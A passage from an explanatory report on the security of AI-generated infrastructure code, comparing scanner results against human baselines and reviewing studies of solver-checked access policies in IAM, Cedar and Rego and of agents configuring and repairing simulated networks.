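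The models reasoned very little, even when allowed to. On simple tasks, they used a median of 29 reasoning tokens out of 886 in the whole answer, which is about 3%, or a sentence or two. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.) On complex tasks, the median was 151 out of more than 18,000, or less than 1%. The experiment therefore measures the effect of allowing a model to think longer about a configuration. It doesn't show how much a model would gain from working through each rule and its consequences. In any case, a 13% reduction is small compared with a ratio of 3.5.

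### What the prompts requested

About half of the findings, as the previous section described, were in files whose prompts requested something insecure, so they partly measure how well the model followed instructions. Shaw classified 33 of the other 48 prompts as requesting a protective state, such as a private storage area, and the other 15 as describing only a function.

The first version of the paper treated all 100 prompts as functional, so Shaw's original abstract, from August 28, gives the 3.21 to 3.87 range without any warning about them. Lokesh Chauhan, a researcher with no previous connection to the project, found the error by examining the published data, and Shaw confirmed and corrected it. Chauhan's own rules classify 41 prompts as protective and only 10 as functional. The two classifications agree on 75 prompts. Most of the other 25 are complex requests that have features of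 both classes, such as private connections combined with a public entry point.

The table gives the matched ratio to the human rate for each class, with the number of generated files in brackets:

| What the prompt requested | Shaw's classification | Chauhan's audit |
|---|---|---|
| An insecure state | 3.72 (543) | 3.73 (532) |
| A protective state | 2.39 (307) | 3.38 (362) |
| A function only | 4.01 (149) | 2.50 (103) |

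Insecure requests do not explain the whole gap. With those requests excluded, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human rate under both classifications, and the ratio for single-resource files rose from 4.9 to 5.45. A model given a protective prompt can also make a storage area private, as requested, and still break rules on logging or encryption that were not in the prompt.

Models' default behavior is much less certain. Only the functional prompts measure it directly, and moving a few of them between classes changes the ratio from 4.0 to 2.5. It also reverses the order, with functional prompts having the highest ratio in one column and the lowest in the other. Shaw proposes a new set of prompts to measure defaults.

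Another weakness of the prompts is that one of the tested models wrote them. Three cloud and security engineers reviewed 18 of the tasks and barely agreed on which posed a meaningful security decision. Their agreement score was 0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### Where the human files came from

The 634 human templates come from three public collections, which the *GenIaC SecBench* card lists as aws-cloudformation-templates, iac-model-evaluation and iac-eval. They were not written for the same 100 prompts, and none of the collections records what engineers run in production.

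The first contains sample templates for CloudFormation users. AWS warns that they are "not meant to be production-ready", but each has passed a syntax and style checker and other basic checks. The second, also published by AWS's CloudFormation team, contains examples that contributors added one service at a time, according to Ecosyste.ms's index of its issues. The third contains the reference answers to *IaC-Eval*, from which several studies in the previous section took their tasks.

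Some of these human-written reference answers do not work. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) ran them for *IaC Generation with LLMs* and found that 89% passed Terraform's first step, which downloads the components a file needs, but only 59% completed the planning step. They found syntax errors, semantic errors and missing packages.

Sample code could make the human rate too high or too low. A short example written to demonstrate one service may leave out logging and encryption, which adds findings. But developers may also have cleaned up the example before publishing it, which removes findings. Shaw does not claim to know which effect is larger.

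The human-written samples may be unusually clean. *Multi-IaC-Eval* (Davidson, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built at AWS from the same three collections, keeping only templates that passed a style checker and Checkov. It lists 223 Terraform files from iac-model-evaluation and 10 from iac-eval. Shaw's whole human set contains only 235 Terraform files, so if the listed numbers are what remained after filtering, as the description suggests, a large share of the available human Terraform files had no Checkov errors to begin with. Models would then be compared with examples that somebody had already prepared to meet the scanner's rules, and a ratio above 1 would be expected even if the models wrote as well as an ordinary engineer.

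### How secure ordinary human code is

Code from working projects is a more realistic standard, and it does badly in scans. The study of 812 open-source projects described earlier has a fuller journal version, Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adoption of security policies by developers in terraform*. They collected the projects from GitHub between September 2022 and April 2023 and removed tutorials, course assignments and deliberately insecure examples. They then checked the Terraform files with Checkov and with tfsec, another scanner, using rules that correspond to published industry standards. Each figure below is the share of checks that the average project passed:

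| Cloud provider | Projects | Checkov | tfsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 401 | 69% | 44% |
| Azure | 137 | 52% | 53% |
| Google Cloud | 274 | 56% | 59% |

The average human-written AWS project failed 31% of its Checkov checks, so even a model that failed every check would have a failure rate only 3.2 times as high. Generated resources could reach Shaw's ratio of 3.5 against such code only if they also faced more checks each. The ratio therefore cannot simply be applied to a team whose own code resembles these projects. The generated CloudFormation files in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark passed 75% of their Checkov checks, compared with 69% for the human-written AWS projects. The tasks and rules differed, so this does not show that the models were better, but it is hard to reconcile with models generally performing more than three times worse than people.

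The people in these projects followed some kinds of security rule more often than others. Only a quarter of the resources that store data had encryption switched on, and 63% of communication links used secure protocols. AWS projects passed more than 80% of the checks against unrestricted administrator rights and against passwords or keys written into the file. Results were weaker for rules against public addresses and access from anywhere, which matter more for a sandbox. Google Cloud projects passed only 62% of these checks in Checkov and 60% in tfsec.

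Some of these failures are less serious than they look. Google Cloud encrypts most data by default, so a file that does not mention encryption may still produce encrypted storage. The projects also date from before AWS tightened some storage defaults in 2023. A scan checks only what is written in the file, and Verdet and colleagues explicitly avoid treating their results as a ranking of the providers' security.

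The human baseline also depends on the scanner. The same AWS projects passed 69% of checks in one tool and 44% in the other, partly because the two cover different rules. Even on rules that both cover, their results conflicted in 326 of 3,026 checks, or about 11%. A manual review of 97 of these conflicts found that Checkov was right in roughly four out of five. In one error, tfsec reported a problem in storage whose owner had correctly blocked public access.

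These projects are also an imperfect sample of professional work. They are all public, and the filter required only two stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, so some may be hobby projects whose owners cared little about security. Companies' private code could be better or worse. To settle whether models do worse than the people they replace, engineers and models would have to write files for the same tasks. Shaw lists such a matched control among the benchmark's next steps.

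## Access policies compared with the permissions requested

Researchers can check mathematically whether an access policy allows what its owner wanted by comparing the requests it allows with the requests it should allow. Scanner results do not show this, whether a person or a model wrote the file. In one such comparison, from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote valid policies almost every time but fully correct ones only about a third of the time.

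### Policies as sets of requests

A request has a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context, such as the time or the network it comes from. Let *C* be the set of requests that the written policy allows, and *I* the set that its owner intends to allow. Exactly one of four relations holds:

- Equivalent: *C* and *I* contain the same requests.
- More permissive: *C* contains everything in *I* and at least one other request.
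- Less permissive: *C* lacks at least one request in *I* and contains nothing outside it.
- Incomparable: each set contains a request that the other lacks.

Suppose that developers should be able to read the files in `project-data/*`, where the asterisk stands for any text. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, give `project-*` as an example of what a model might write instead. The table adds two other possible mistakes:

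| Pattern in the policy | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked | Relation to the intended policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `project-data/*` | Nothing | Nothing | Equivalent |
| `project-*` | `project-payroll/may.csv` | Nothing | More permissive |
| `project-data/public/*` | Nothing | `project-data/plan.txt` | Less permissive |
| `project-data-*` | `project-data-old/plan.txt` | `project-data/plan.txt` | Incomparable |

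Nobody can try every possible request, so researchers use an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"). This is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, or proves that there are none. The comparison has four steps:

1. Translate each policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests it allows. A rule applies if the principal, action, resource and context all match. The policy allows a request if at least one allow rule applies and no deny rule does.
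2. Ask the solver for a request that is in *C* but not in *I*.
3. Ask it for a request that is in *I* but not in *C*.
4. Combine the answers. If neither request exists, the policies are equivalent. If only the first exists, the written policy is more permissive, and if only the second exists, it is less permissive. If both exist, the policies are incomparable.

For `project-*`, the solver finds a name in step 2, such as `project-payroll/may.csv`. It finds none in step 3, because every name that starts with `project-data/` also starts with `project-`. The written policy is therefore more permissive, and a request for the name found in step 2 proves it.

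Model counting measures the size of the difference. A counting program represents each formula as an automaton, a diagram of states that reads a name one character at a time, and counts the paths that end in acceptance. Names could be infinitely long, so the program needs a length limit. With a limit of 100 characters and 95 printable characters to choose from, `project-*` matches about 95⁵, or 7.7 billion, times as many names as `project-data/*`, because it leaves five more characters free. The count includes names not in use, so if the company has no other storage area whose name starts with `project-`, the mistake exposes nothing until somebody creates one.

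The method is exact, but it does not always finish. When Vatsa, Hall and Eiers compared 546 altered AWS policies with their originals, the solver ran out of time on 26. Of the rest, 302 were more permissive than the original, 48 less permissive, 44 incomparable and 126 equivalent. The alterations were artificial, so these numbers do not measure how often people or models make errors.

### Three ways to request an AWS policy

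In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) asked GPT-4 to write IAM policies from three styles of prompt. They allowed one attempt at each and gave no worked examples.

| Style of prompt | Policies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A list of individual requests to allow or deny | 100 | On average, a policy treated 83.82% of the listed requests correctly |
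| A loose description in English | 47 | Most policies were incomparable with the reference policy |
| A fixed syntax with exact names | 47 | The majority of policies were more precise |

The text of the paper gives no percentages for the four relations.

GPT-4's average score of 83.82% may be no better than that of a policy that allows everything. Each list contained 30 to 150 requests that should be allowed and only 5 to 20 that should be denied. If the researchers drew these numbers evenly from their ranges, allowing every request would have scored about 86%. The paper does not separate wrongly allowed requests from wrongly blocked ones, so the average does not show whether GPT-4's policies were safe.

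The poor result for loose English partly reflects missing information. One prompt asked for Alice to be able to read objects "in the public bucket" (an S3 storage area), while the structured version gave the bucket's name, `public-bucket`. A model that guesses the name `public` produces an incomparable policy, since it allows access to the wrong bucket but not the right one. The researchers inspected the policies, found them too broad, and blamed the imprecise prompts.

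In the follow-up study, Vatsa and colleagues tried to remove this problem by having each model write its own description. The model explained a policy in English, then wrote a new policy from that explanation alone in a fresh conversation. A solver then compared the new policy with the original. The test used 587 AWS policies, most of them altered copies of 41 originals from user forums.

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, mostly did well. All except Claude produced an equivalent policy in 86.4% to 93.7% of cases, and Grok 3 did best. Claude produced one in 36.0% of cases, and models without reasoning did so in 15.4% to 45.8%. The paper's conclusion that models cannot reliably rebuild a policy from their own explanation is therefore much better supported for some models than for others.

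Claude's explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were nevertheless very similar. Across all the reasoning models, similarity scores from a program that compares the meaning of two texts ranged from 90.7% to 96.0%. Such a score is a poor security check, because two explanations would be rated almost identical if their only difference was that one said `project-` and the other said `project-data/`.

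The same models were bad at predicting which requests a policy allows. Given a policy and 20 requests, half of which it allowed, they labelled only 59.1% to 67.9% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be because a model can rebuild a policy from an explanation that repeats its names and patterns, but has to work out how the rules interact to predict their effect. Asking a model whether its policy would block a request is therefore a weak substitute for sending the request.

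Vatsa and colleagues also argue that using a language model to write policies is paradoxical. If an owner can specify the permissions completely, an ordinary program can turn the specification into a policy without a language model. If the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing to check the model's policy against. But an owner can often state a few firm limits without specifying everything, such as that a sandbox must never write to the payroll files. A solver can check a policy against those limits, whoever wrote it.

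### Upper and lower limits on a policy

Recent studies do this in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) also uses Cedar to restrict AI agents. Cedar's `permit` and `forbid` rules combine as allow and deny rules do in AWS, and Cedar includes a tool that translates policies into formulas for a solver.

In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) tested models on 375 written requirements, each with a set of solver checks. A floor check specifies requests that the policy must allow, and a policy that fails it is too restrictive. A ceiling check sets the most that the policy may allow, and a policy that fails it is too permissive. A third kind of check requires the policy to allow at least one request from a given group, which catches policies that deny everything. A policy counted as correct only if it passed every check.

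| Model | Valid policies | Fully correct policies | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.87% | 33.60% | 71.10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.67% | 73.12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after special training | 99.20% | 46.93% | 80.78% |

Each model had one attempt and received no feedback. Most of the two large models' failures were errors in the logic of the policies rather than in Cedar's grammar.

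One requirement shows how such a failure can arise. Finance managers may not issue any payments outside business hours. During business hours, they may pay any invoice from the corporate network, but only approved invoices from elsewhere. A plausible answer, with the names shortened here, has two rules:

```
permit payment when { financeManager && businessHours && approved };
permit payment when { financeManager && corporateNetwork };
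```

The second rule lacks the business-hours condition, so a manager in the office can issue a payment at three in the morning. Each rule looks reasonable on its own. The ceiling check finds the mistake. Adding a `forbid` rule for every payment outside business hours is one way to correct it.

Some of the failures may come from unclear requirements. Zhou and colleagues reworded this example for publication to spell out the allowed and denied cases, so the models may have received a vaguer version. Software and language models also generated the checks, and people reviewed only a sample. The specially trained Qwen model learned from requirements and checks made the same way, which may have taught it how this benchmark resolves ambiguities. Its lead over much larger models is therefore weak evidence that it would write better policies elsewhere.

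In a separate experiment, an earlier version of the trained Qwen model solved 7.81% of 256 requirements for one invented organisation. It solved 58.20% when it also received the list of checks, which suggests that much of its success depends on knowing what a requirement means.

In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) tried settling what a policy should mean before anyone writes it. A model splits the requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer (a person or another model) approves each one. Software combines the approved conditions into minimum and maximum limits on access. The model then writes a policy, and the solver returns any failures for correction. Of 200 policies written this way, 89.0% were equivalent to an independently produced reference, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote them directly.

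The solver cannot correct a mistake in the approved conditions. In one of their examples, band members may download their own album, and a careless reading turns this into a rule for anyone with the role "band member", including members of other bands. If the reviewer accepts that reading, the policy will satisfy every check and still be wrong. (*CloudFix* (2025) applies solver checks to repairing existing cloud policies.)

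### Conditions that disappear in Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a program that makes access decisions for other software, including Kubernetes. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, gave Claude 372 access rules in English. They compared a single prompt with a process that broke the task into steps. Both methods produced code for 77 rules, and the researchers looked for three kinds of omission among them:

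| Missing from the code | Single prompt | Structured steps |
|---|---|---|
| A deny rule, where the sentence forbids something | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 1 of 8 |
| A check that the user owns the resource | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 |
| A check on the resource's status | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0 of 9 |

These percentages rest on very few policies. With five failures in eight, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 91%.

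A missing ownership condition gives people access to each other's data. Take the sentence "Patients may view their own records." A faulty translation might read:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.subject.role == "patient"
  input.action == "view"
  input.resource.type == "record"
}
```

If a policy is meant to let patients view only their own records but omits the line `input.resource.owner == input.subject.id`, every patient can view every record. Similarly, if clerks are meant to cancel only pending orders but the code doesn't check the order's status, they can also cancel orders that have already shipped.

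Compiling reveals neither mistake, because a rule with one condition too few is still well formed and the compiler never sees the English sentence.

Even negative tests can miss the problem, since the single-prompt policies passed 96.1% of theirs despite the omissions. For example, the faulty code above passes a test in which a visitor asks for a patient's record, because the visitor lacks the patient role. A test exposes the fault only if one patient asks for another patient's record.

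The structured process extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose from the sentence. It checks them against a list of accepted terms, generates the code and returns compiler and style errors to the model for up to three rounds. Separate software looks for phrases such as "their own" or "pending" and reports an error if the code has no matching condition. This check probably explains the perfect scores for ownership and status. The process does not yet have a similar check for conditions like "during business hours".

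The full process produced successful code for 50.3% of the 372 rules, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. Most of that gap comes from rules for which the single prompt returned no code. On the 77 rules that both methods handled, the success rate was 90.9% for the full process and 74.0% for the single prompt.

Success here meant compiling, following style rules and passing generated tests, which is a weaker standard than a solver comparison. The structured process also changed some test requests to fit the conditions in the generated code, so a policy with the wrong condition could still pass.

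### When a missing deny rule matters

The 62.5% figure is not a rate of security holes, because the typical failure can still block the prohibited action. In that failure, the code for a sentence such as "Nurses may not change prescriptions" contained `default allow := false` and no deny rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy count this as wrong because no rule prohibits the action. But if the program that enforces the policy checks only whether `allow` is true, it refuses the request from everyone, including nurses. All 77 single-prompt policies had a correct default.

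The missing rule becomes dangerous when another rule grants the access. Suppose the hospital also has a rule that all staff may edit patient files, which include prescriptions. Nurses are staff, so the request now goes through. In AWS or Cedar, an explicit deny would override the broader permission. Rego doesn't give deny rules priority by default, so the allow rule or the enforcing program must also check `deny`.

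If a policy has no deny rule and the enforcing program checks only `deny`, Open Policy Agent returns no value for `deny`, and the program may treat this as permission.

An incorrect deny rule can be worse than none. The code `allow if not deny` appears to implement the sentence that forbids nurses from changing prescriptions, but it lets everyone who is not a nurse change them. The structured process includes an instruction to the model not to use this pattern for prohibitions.

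Default deny is enough for a sandbox whose only rule permits one narrow action. An explicit deny on the most sensitive resources still helps, because it can protect them if somebody later adds an overly broad permission.

### Policies for existing applications

Requirements in benchmarks are usually a few sentences long, but in a working application they may be scattered across code, comments and documentation. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the code, comments and documentation from 228 public projects, but not the developers' own policies. After automatic error correction, 99% to 100% of the generated policies were valid.

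Two other models then wrote test requests with the expected answers. The generated policies matched these answers in 98.2% to 99.6% of tests for OpenFGA, a language based on relationships between users and objects, 82.0% to 86.5% for Cedar, and 76.3% to 80.2% for Rego. Most OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more. The share of valid policies stayed high as the decisions became more complex, but the share of correct answers fell.

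These tests cover a sample of requests, and some expected answers were wrong. Reviewers accepted 91.5% to 96.9% of the tests they examined, depending on the language. The process rechecked every test that disagreed with the policy, which may have raised agreement somewhat.

The choice of standard can determine whether a generated policy counts as too permissive. In one photo-sharing project, the developers' policy let a single named user view a certain album, while the generated policy let any logged-in user view it. Mostofa and colleagues regard this as a sensible generalisation of a hard-coded rule, but a solver that used the developers' policy as the standard would count every other logged-in user's access as wrongly allowed.

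### How much access people grant

Policies written by people often allow far more than a program needs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 public applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs short pieces of code, called functions, on demand, in *Permissions on the Loose*. Their software traced each function's calls to AWS, identified the permissions those calls required and compared them with those the developers had granted.

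It found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, of which the software judged 1,896 necessary. A minority of applications, the 184 that used wildcards for actions, accounted for about 98% of the permissions granted. The applications without such wildcards had an average of 14.7 permissions each, and 44.1% of them had more than they needed.

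Much of the excess comes from sharing one policy among several functions, as 88.6% of the applications did. One task-management application had five functions that each needed a single database permission. Its shared policy gave each function six permissions, so the function that only lists tasks could also delete them.

These figures may overstate the problem because the software can mistake a necessary permission for an unnecessary one when it misses a call, such as one made through certain third-party libraries. When the researchers ran functions from four applications with reduced policies, one failed because of a missed call. The software also counts actions without considering how many resources they reach, which may hide some excess, since 354 applications used a wildcard covering every resource.

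The 47.7% is not directly comparable with the models' failure rates, because it measures access beyond what the code uses, while the model tests measure whether a policy is broader or narrower than what was requested. Still, a slightly broad policy from a model may be narrower than what a developer would have written, such as `s3:*`, which allows every S3 action.

A team also cannot rely on people to notice such mistakes by reading the policies. Vatsa and colleagues asked 41 software engineers and graduate students to review AWS policies. Only 25 correctly listed everything that an overly broad policy allowed. In another task, only 16 recognised that a change to a policy had removed no access, because the two versions looked different but were equivalent. With a summary generated from the policy's formula, 38 recognised this, although they had already seen the policies once.

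## Firewall and network configurations tested in simulation

Researchers can also test a configuration by loading it into a simulated network and checking which machines can reach which others. In studies from 2026, the best agents got most of the requested connections working when they could test their own changes, but models rarely repaired a large broken network completely in one attempt. These studies provide much less evidence about whether the networks blocked unwanted traffic, and very few involve firewalls.

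### Two ways to test behaviour

A behavioural test needs a list of connections that must work and a list of connections that must fail. In the one-service sandbox described earlier, only one connection must work. The second list could include attempts to reach another port on the same machine, another IPv4 address and an IPv6 address.

An analyser such as Batfish needs only the configuration files and a map of how the devices connect. It calculates which routes (paths to other networks) each router would learn from its neighbours, then traces packets from router to router to find where they would arrive or where a device would drop them. Because it handles whole ranges of addresses at once, it can cover far more traffic than anyone could send. The accuracy of its results depends on how accurately it models each manufacturer's equipment.

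An emulator runs the manufacturers' own router software on virtual machines and sends real packets between them. The emulator reproduces details that an analyser may get wrong, including the devices' error messages, but it checks only the connections that someone thinks to test.

### Agents that test their own work

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) tested AI agents on emulated networks of several routers. Its 96 kinds of task are based on manuals and tutorials, and each has five variants with different addresses and device names. The agent received a request in English and had up to 20 turns. In each turn it could read the current configurations, change them, run diagnostic commands such as `ping`, wait or submit its work. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved.

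The agents used two Qwen3 and two DeepSeek V4 models, each with and without a reasoning mode in which the model thinks at length before acting. A run passed only if the network passed every test:

| Model | Runs passed, reasoning off | Runs passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.2% | 73.8% |

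Reasoning made DeepSeek V4 Pro perform worse, partly because in 7.9% of its runs the model issued several actions in one turn, received an error message and submitted without having configured anything.

The similarity between an agent's commands and a reference solution poorly predicted whether its network worked. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.51 out of 1 for similarity, although fewer than one in 20 of its networks worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.80 in its best setting, because different commands can produce the same behaviour.

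The weaker models were also unreliable at deciding when to submit. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B submitted a correct configuration in 37.9% of runs and a faulty one in 40.0%. Without reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted a correct configuration in 73.1% of runs and a faulty one in 3.3%. Most of its other runs reached the turn limit, and in about half of those it had already produced a working network.

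One successful run shows why testing matters. Four routers, Core, Aria, Brick and Eason, formed a ring. One requirement was to stop Eason from reaching a network behind Core. The agent first made Core announce that network to Aria as unreachable, and Core accepted the command. A check then showed that Aria had lost its route, while Eason still had one through Brick. The command had also silently replaced a rule that the agent needed for a different requirement.

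The agent restored the old rule and blocked the route on Eason itself, once for each neighbour. In the final test, Aria and Brick received replies to all five of their pings and Eason received none. If the agent had stopped when Core accepted its first command, it would have cut off the wrong router and left the forbidden path open.

This run included a negative test because the request contained a prohibition. Liu and colleagues wrote negative tests only for explicit prohibitions in a request, and they acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still announce routes it should keep private. They do not report separate results for wanted and unwanted traffic. The 85.2% therefore measures how often an agent did what the request described, and the share of networks that also blocked everything else could be lower.

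Some failures would be serious in a sandbox. In one task, an agent replaced the requested addresses with its own numbering scheme, producing a network that was consistent but wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that software around the agent should compare each proposed change with the addresses in the task before applying it.

### Repairing a broken network

A list of hand-written tests always leaves some traffic unchecked. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, reduced this problem by starting from a working network. Their benchmark, Cornetto, from April 2026, uses Batfish to derive a list of properties that the working network satisfies:

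- Reachability: traffic from a router can reach a range of addresses.
- Isolation: traffic from a router cannot reach a range of addresses.
- Waypointing: traffic always passes through a certain router on its way.
- Load balancing: traffic divides over a certain number of paths.

Software then introduces between one and eight faults. The model receives the faulty files, a map of the network and the list of violated properties, and proposes a repair. Batfish recalculates the network's behaviour and compares it with the original. The 231 scenarios cover networks with 20 to 754 devices. The average network has about 16,000 lines of configuration, and the faults change less than half a percent of them.

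The two main scores use the same denominator. Let *F* be the number of violated properties that the repair restores, *U* the number that it leaves violated, and *R* the number of healthy properties that it breaks:

Fix score = *F* / (*F* + *U* + *R*)

Regression rate = *R* / (*F* + *U* + *R*)

Suppose a fault cuts ten connections, and a repair restores all ten but also opens one forbidden path. The repair's fix score is 10/11, or 91%, and its regression rate is 9%, but for a sandbox it is a failure. The benchmark's stricter success rate counts only repairs that restore every connection without causing a regression.

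| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |

Claude fully repaired almost as many networks as GPT-5.2 and did less than half as much new damage. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, had the lowest regression rate of the nine models (2.0%) but restored almost nothing, so a low rate means little without successful repairs.

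Unlike the agents in NetConfArena, these models could not test a repair and try again, although they got one retry if software could not read their answer. The networks were also much larger, and most scenarios contained several faults. These differences are reasons not to compare the 25.5% directly with the 85.2%. As the number of faults grew, the models tended to find some and overlook the rest. They almost always did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the faulty files, even though the shorter version left out thousands of irrelevant lines.

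Cornetto in principle checks whether unwanted traffic stays blocked, because isolation is one of its four properties. But Protogeros and colleagues do not report results by property, so a regression rate of 8.6% could reflect mainly lost connections, mainly newly allowed traffic, or a mixture. Some of the faults to be repaired remove a filter, so that a router announces internal addresses to outsiders. However, both faults in access-control lists add a line that denies too much, so repairing them means allowing traffic that was blocked.

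The four properties don't include ports or protocols. If one machine is already allowed to reach another on port 443, a repair that also opens the remote-login port leaves all four unchanged. A firewall test would have to check ports and protocols too.

### Requests that contradict a standing policy

Cornetto assumes that the original network was right. In practice, somebody may request a change that an existing policy forbids. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) tested whether models notice such conflicts. For example, a university might block its dormitories from using a service, then receive a request to let one computer use it. If that computer is in a dormitory, the request breaks the policy, but the wording of the two rules does not show the conflict.

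A benchmark from September 2026 has 2,224 synthetic cases, 437 of which contain a conflict over access, traffic paths, or bandwidth. In the first set of tests, the models missed between 32% and 58% of conflicts. GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt missed the fewest, but it also raised false alarms in 47% of harmless cases. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on such cases raised few false alarms but missed 57% of conflicts.

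A random forest, a much simpler statistical method that learned from labelled examples, missed only 6% and raised false alarms in 16% of harmless cases. But it performed poorly on unfamiliar services. When the mix of services changed, the F1 score of the system that used it fell from 0.84 to 0.56.

(Zhang and colleagues give a miss rate of 35% to 48% for language models in their abstract, but assign the same range to older methods without language models in their evaluation.)

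The models' main handicap was missing information, so the researchers gave them tools to look it up. NetInspector can find out which group a computer belongs to, which path its traffic takes, which access rule applies and how much bandwidth is available. It must consult at least one of these facts before it approves a request. The table compares it with a simple prompt:

| Model | Missed conflicts, simple prompt | Missed conflicts, NetInspector | False alarms, simple prompt | False alarms, NetInspector |
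|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 | 19 | 57 | 29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 133 | 53 | 5 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 146 | 66 | 11 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 | 84 | 83 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 | 116 | 573 | 83 |

With the tools, four of the five models missed fewer conflicts, but Gemini missed more. Zhang and colleagues report a miss rate of about 3% for the full system, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. If the test contained all 437 conflicts, the miss rates would range from 4% for Claude to 27% for Gemini.

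To save time on large networks, the system first discards every standing policy that shares no named group, machine or service with the request, which removes about 90% of the comparisons. If the filter compares only the names as written, it could discard a rule about all traffic from "dorms" when the request mentions only the address of one computer in the dorms, and so miss the kind of conflict the system is meant to find. The evaluation of the filter reports how many comparisons it saves but not how many conflicts it misses.

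### Ambiguous requests and the order of rules

Some errors come from the wording of the request, and a better model can't always correct them. In *Trust, But Verify*, Soares, Franco and colleagues (2025) asked four AI tools for a program that "blocks pings between even hosts and odd hosts", meaning that even-numbered machines should be unable to ping odd-numbered ones. DeepSeek interpreted the request as intended, but ChatGPT, Copilot and BlackBox.ai did not and wrote the wrong program. After the researchers reworded the request, all four tools solved the task.

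Ordered lists create an ambiguity that is harder to see, because a request for a new rule usually doesn't mention its position. Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, demonstrate this with a route map. A route map resembles an access-control list, but it decides which routes a router accepts or announces. In simplified form, theirs contained three rules:

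```
1. deny   routes that passed through certain networks
2. deny   routes to certain addresses
3. permit routes with preference 300
```

The operator then requested a rule that permits routes to 100.0.0.0/16 carrying the label 300:3 and sets their metric, a number that routers use to compare paths, to 55. GPT-4 wrote this rule correctly. But consider a route that matches both the new rule and one of the existing deny rules:

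| Position of the new rule | First rule that matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The new permit rule | Permitted, with metric 55 |
| Bottom | An existing deny rule | Denied |

Both lists contain the same four correct rules. The request doesn't determine whether the new permission is an exception to the old prohibitions or applies only where they don't, so the operator has to decide.

A misplaced allow rule in a firewall can open a path that an older rule blocked, and a misplaced block rule can be just as harmful. If somebody adds a rule blocking a dangerous address below a rule that permits all web traffic, the block never applies to web traffic, and everything continues to work.

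Mondal and colleagues built a prototype called Clarify that asks the operator a question to decide whether a new rule goes at the top or the bottom of a list. It uses Batfish to find a route that the two resulting lists treat differently, shows both outcomes and inserts the rule according to the answer. The method could be extended to positions in between, where only existing rules that overlap with the new one can affect the choice. It could ask about the middle overlapping rule first and discard half of the possible positions after each answer. 100 overlapping rules leave 101 possible positions, so seven questions would be enough.

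Overlapping rules are common in real networks. Among 237 access-control lists at a large cloud provider, 69 had at least one overlap with conflicting actions, and 48 of those had more than 20. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 lists had conflicting overlaps. Many were harmless in themselves, such as a narrow permit followed by a general deny. The share was about 18.6% after excluding cases where one rule lies entirely inside another.

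In a small test with three routers, GPT-4 wrote every requested rule correctly on the first attempt. The operator still had to answer 17 questions to complete the 14 route maps. The test did not include access-control lists, and the prototype cannot yet insert rules into them.

Clarify also has GPT-4 restate each request as a precise specification. The operator reads the specification, and then Batfish compares the new rule with it. If GPT-4 misunderstands the request in the same way when writing the rule and the specification, the comparison succeeds and only the operator can notice the mistake. Clarify's questions also can't reveal that the requested rule was a bad idea.

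### Checkers between the model and the device

Several designs prevent a model from sending commands directly to a device. The firewall prototype by Taghiyev and Aslanbayli, from December 2025, has the model fill in a form instead. The process has four steps:

1. The model matches names in the request, such as "HR laptops", with entries in a catalogue of the organisation's machines and services.
2. It fills in a form with fixed fields, including the action, protocol, source, destination, ports and times.
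3. Ordinary software checks the form.
4. Other software translates it into commands for a firewall by the manufacturer Palo Alto.

The translation doesn't use a language model, so the same form always produces the same commands, and the model can't invent commands that the firewall doesn't have. But a complete and valid form can still be wrong. "Payroll" could refer to an outside service, an internal network or an application, and an outdated catalogue can point a valid rule at the wrong machine. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli attribute most of the failures in their tests to ambiguous requests and to unusual features of the firewall's command language.

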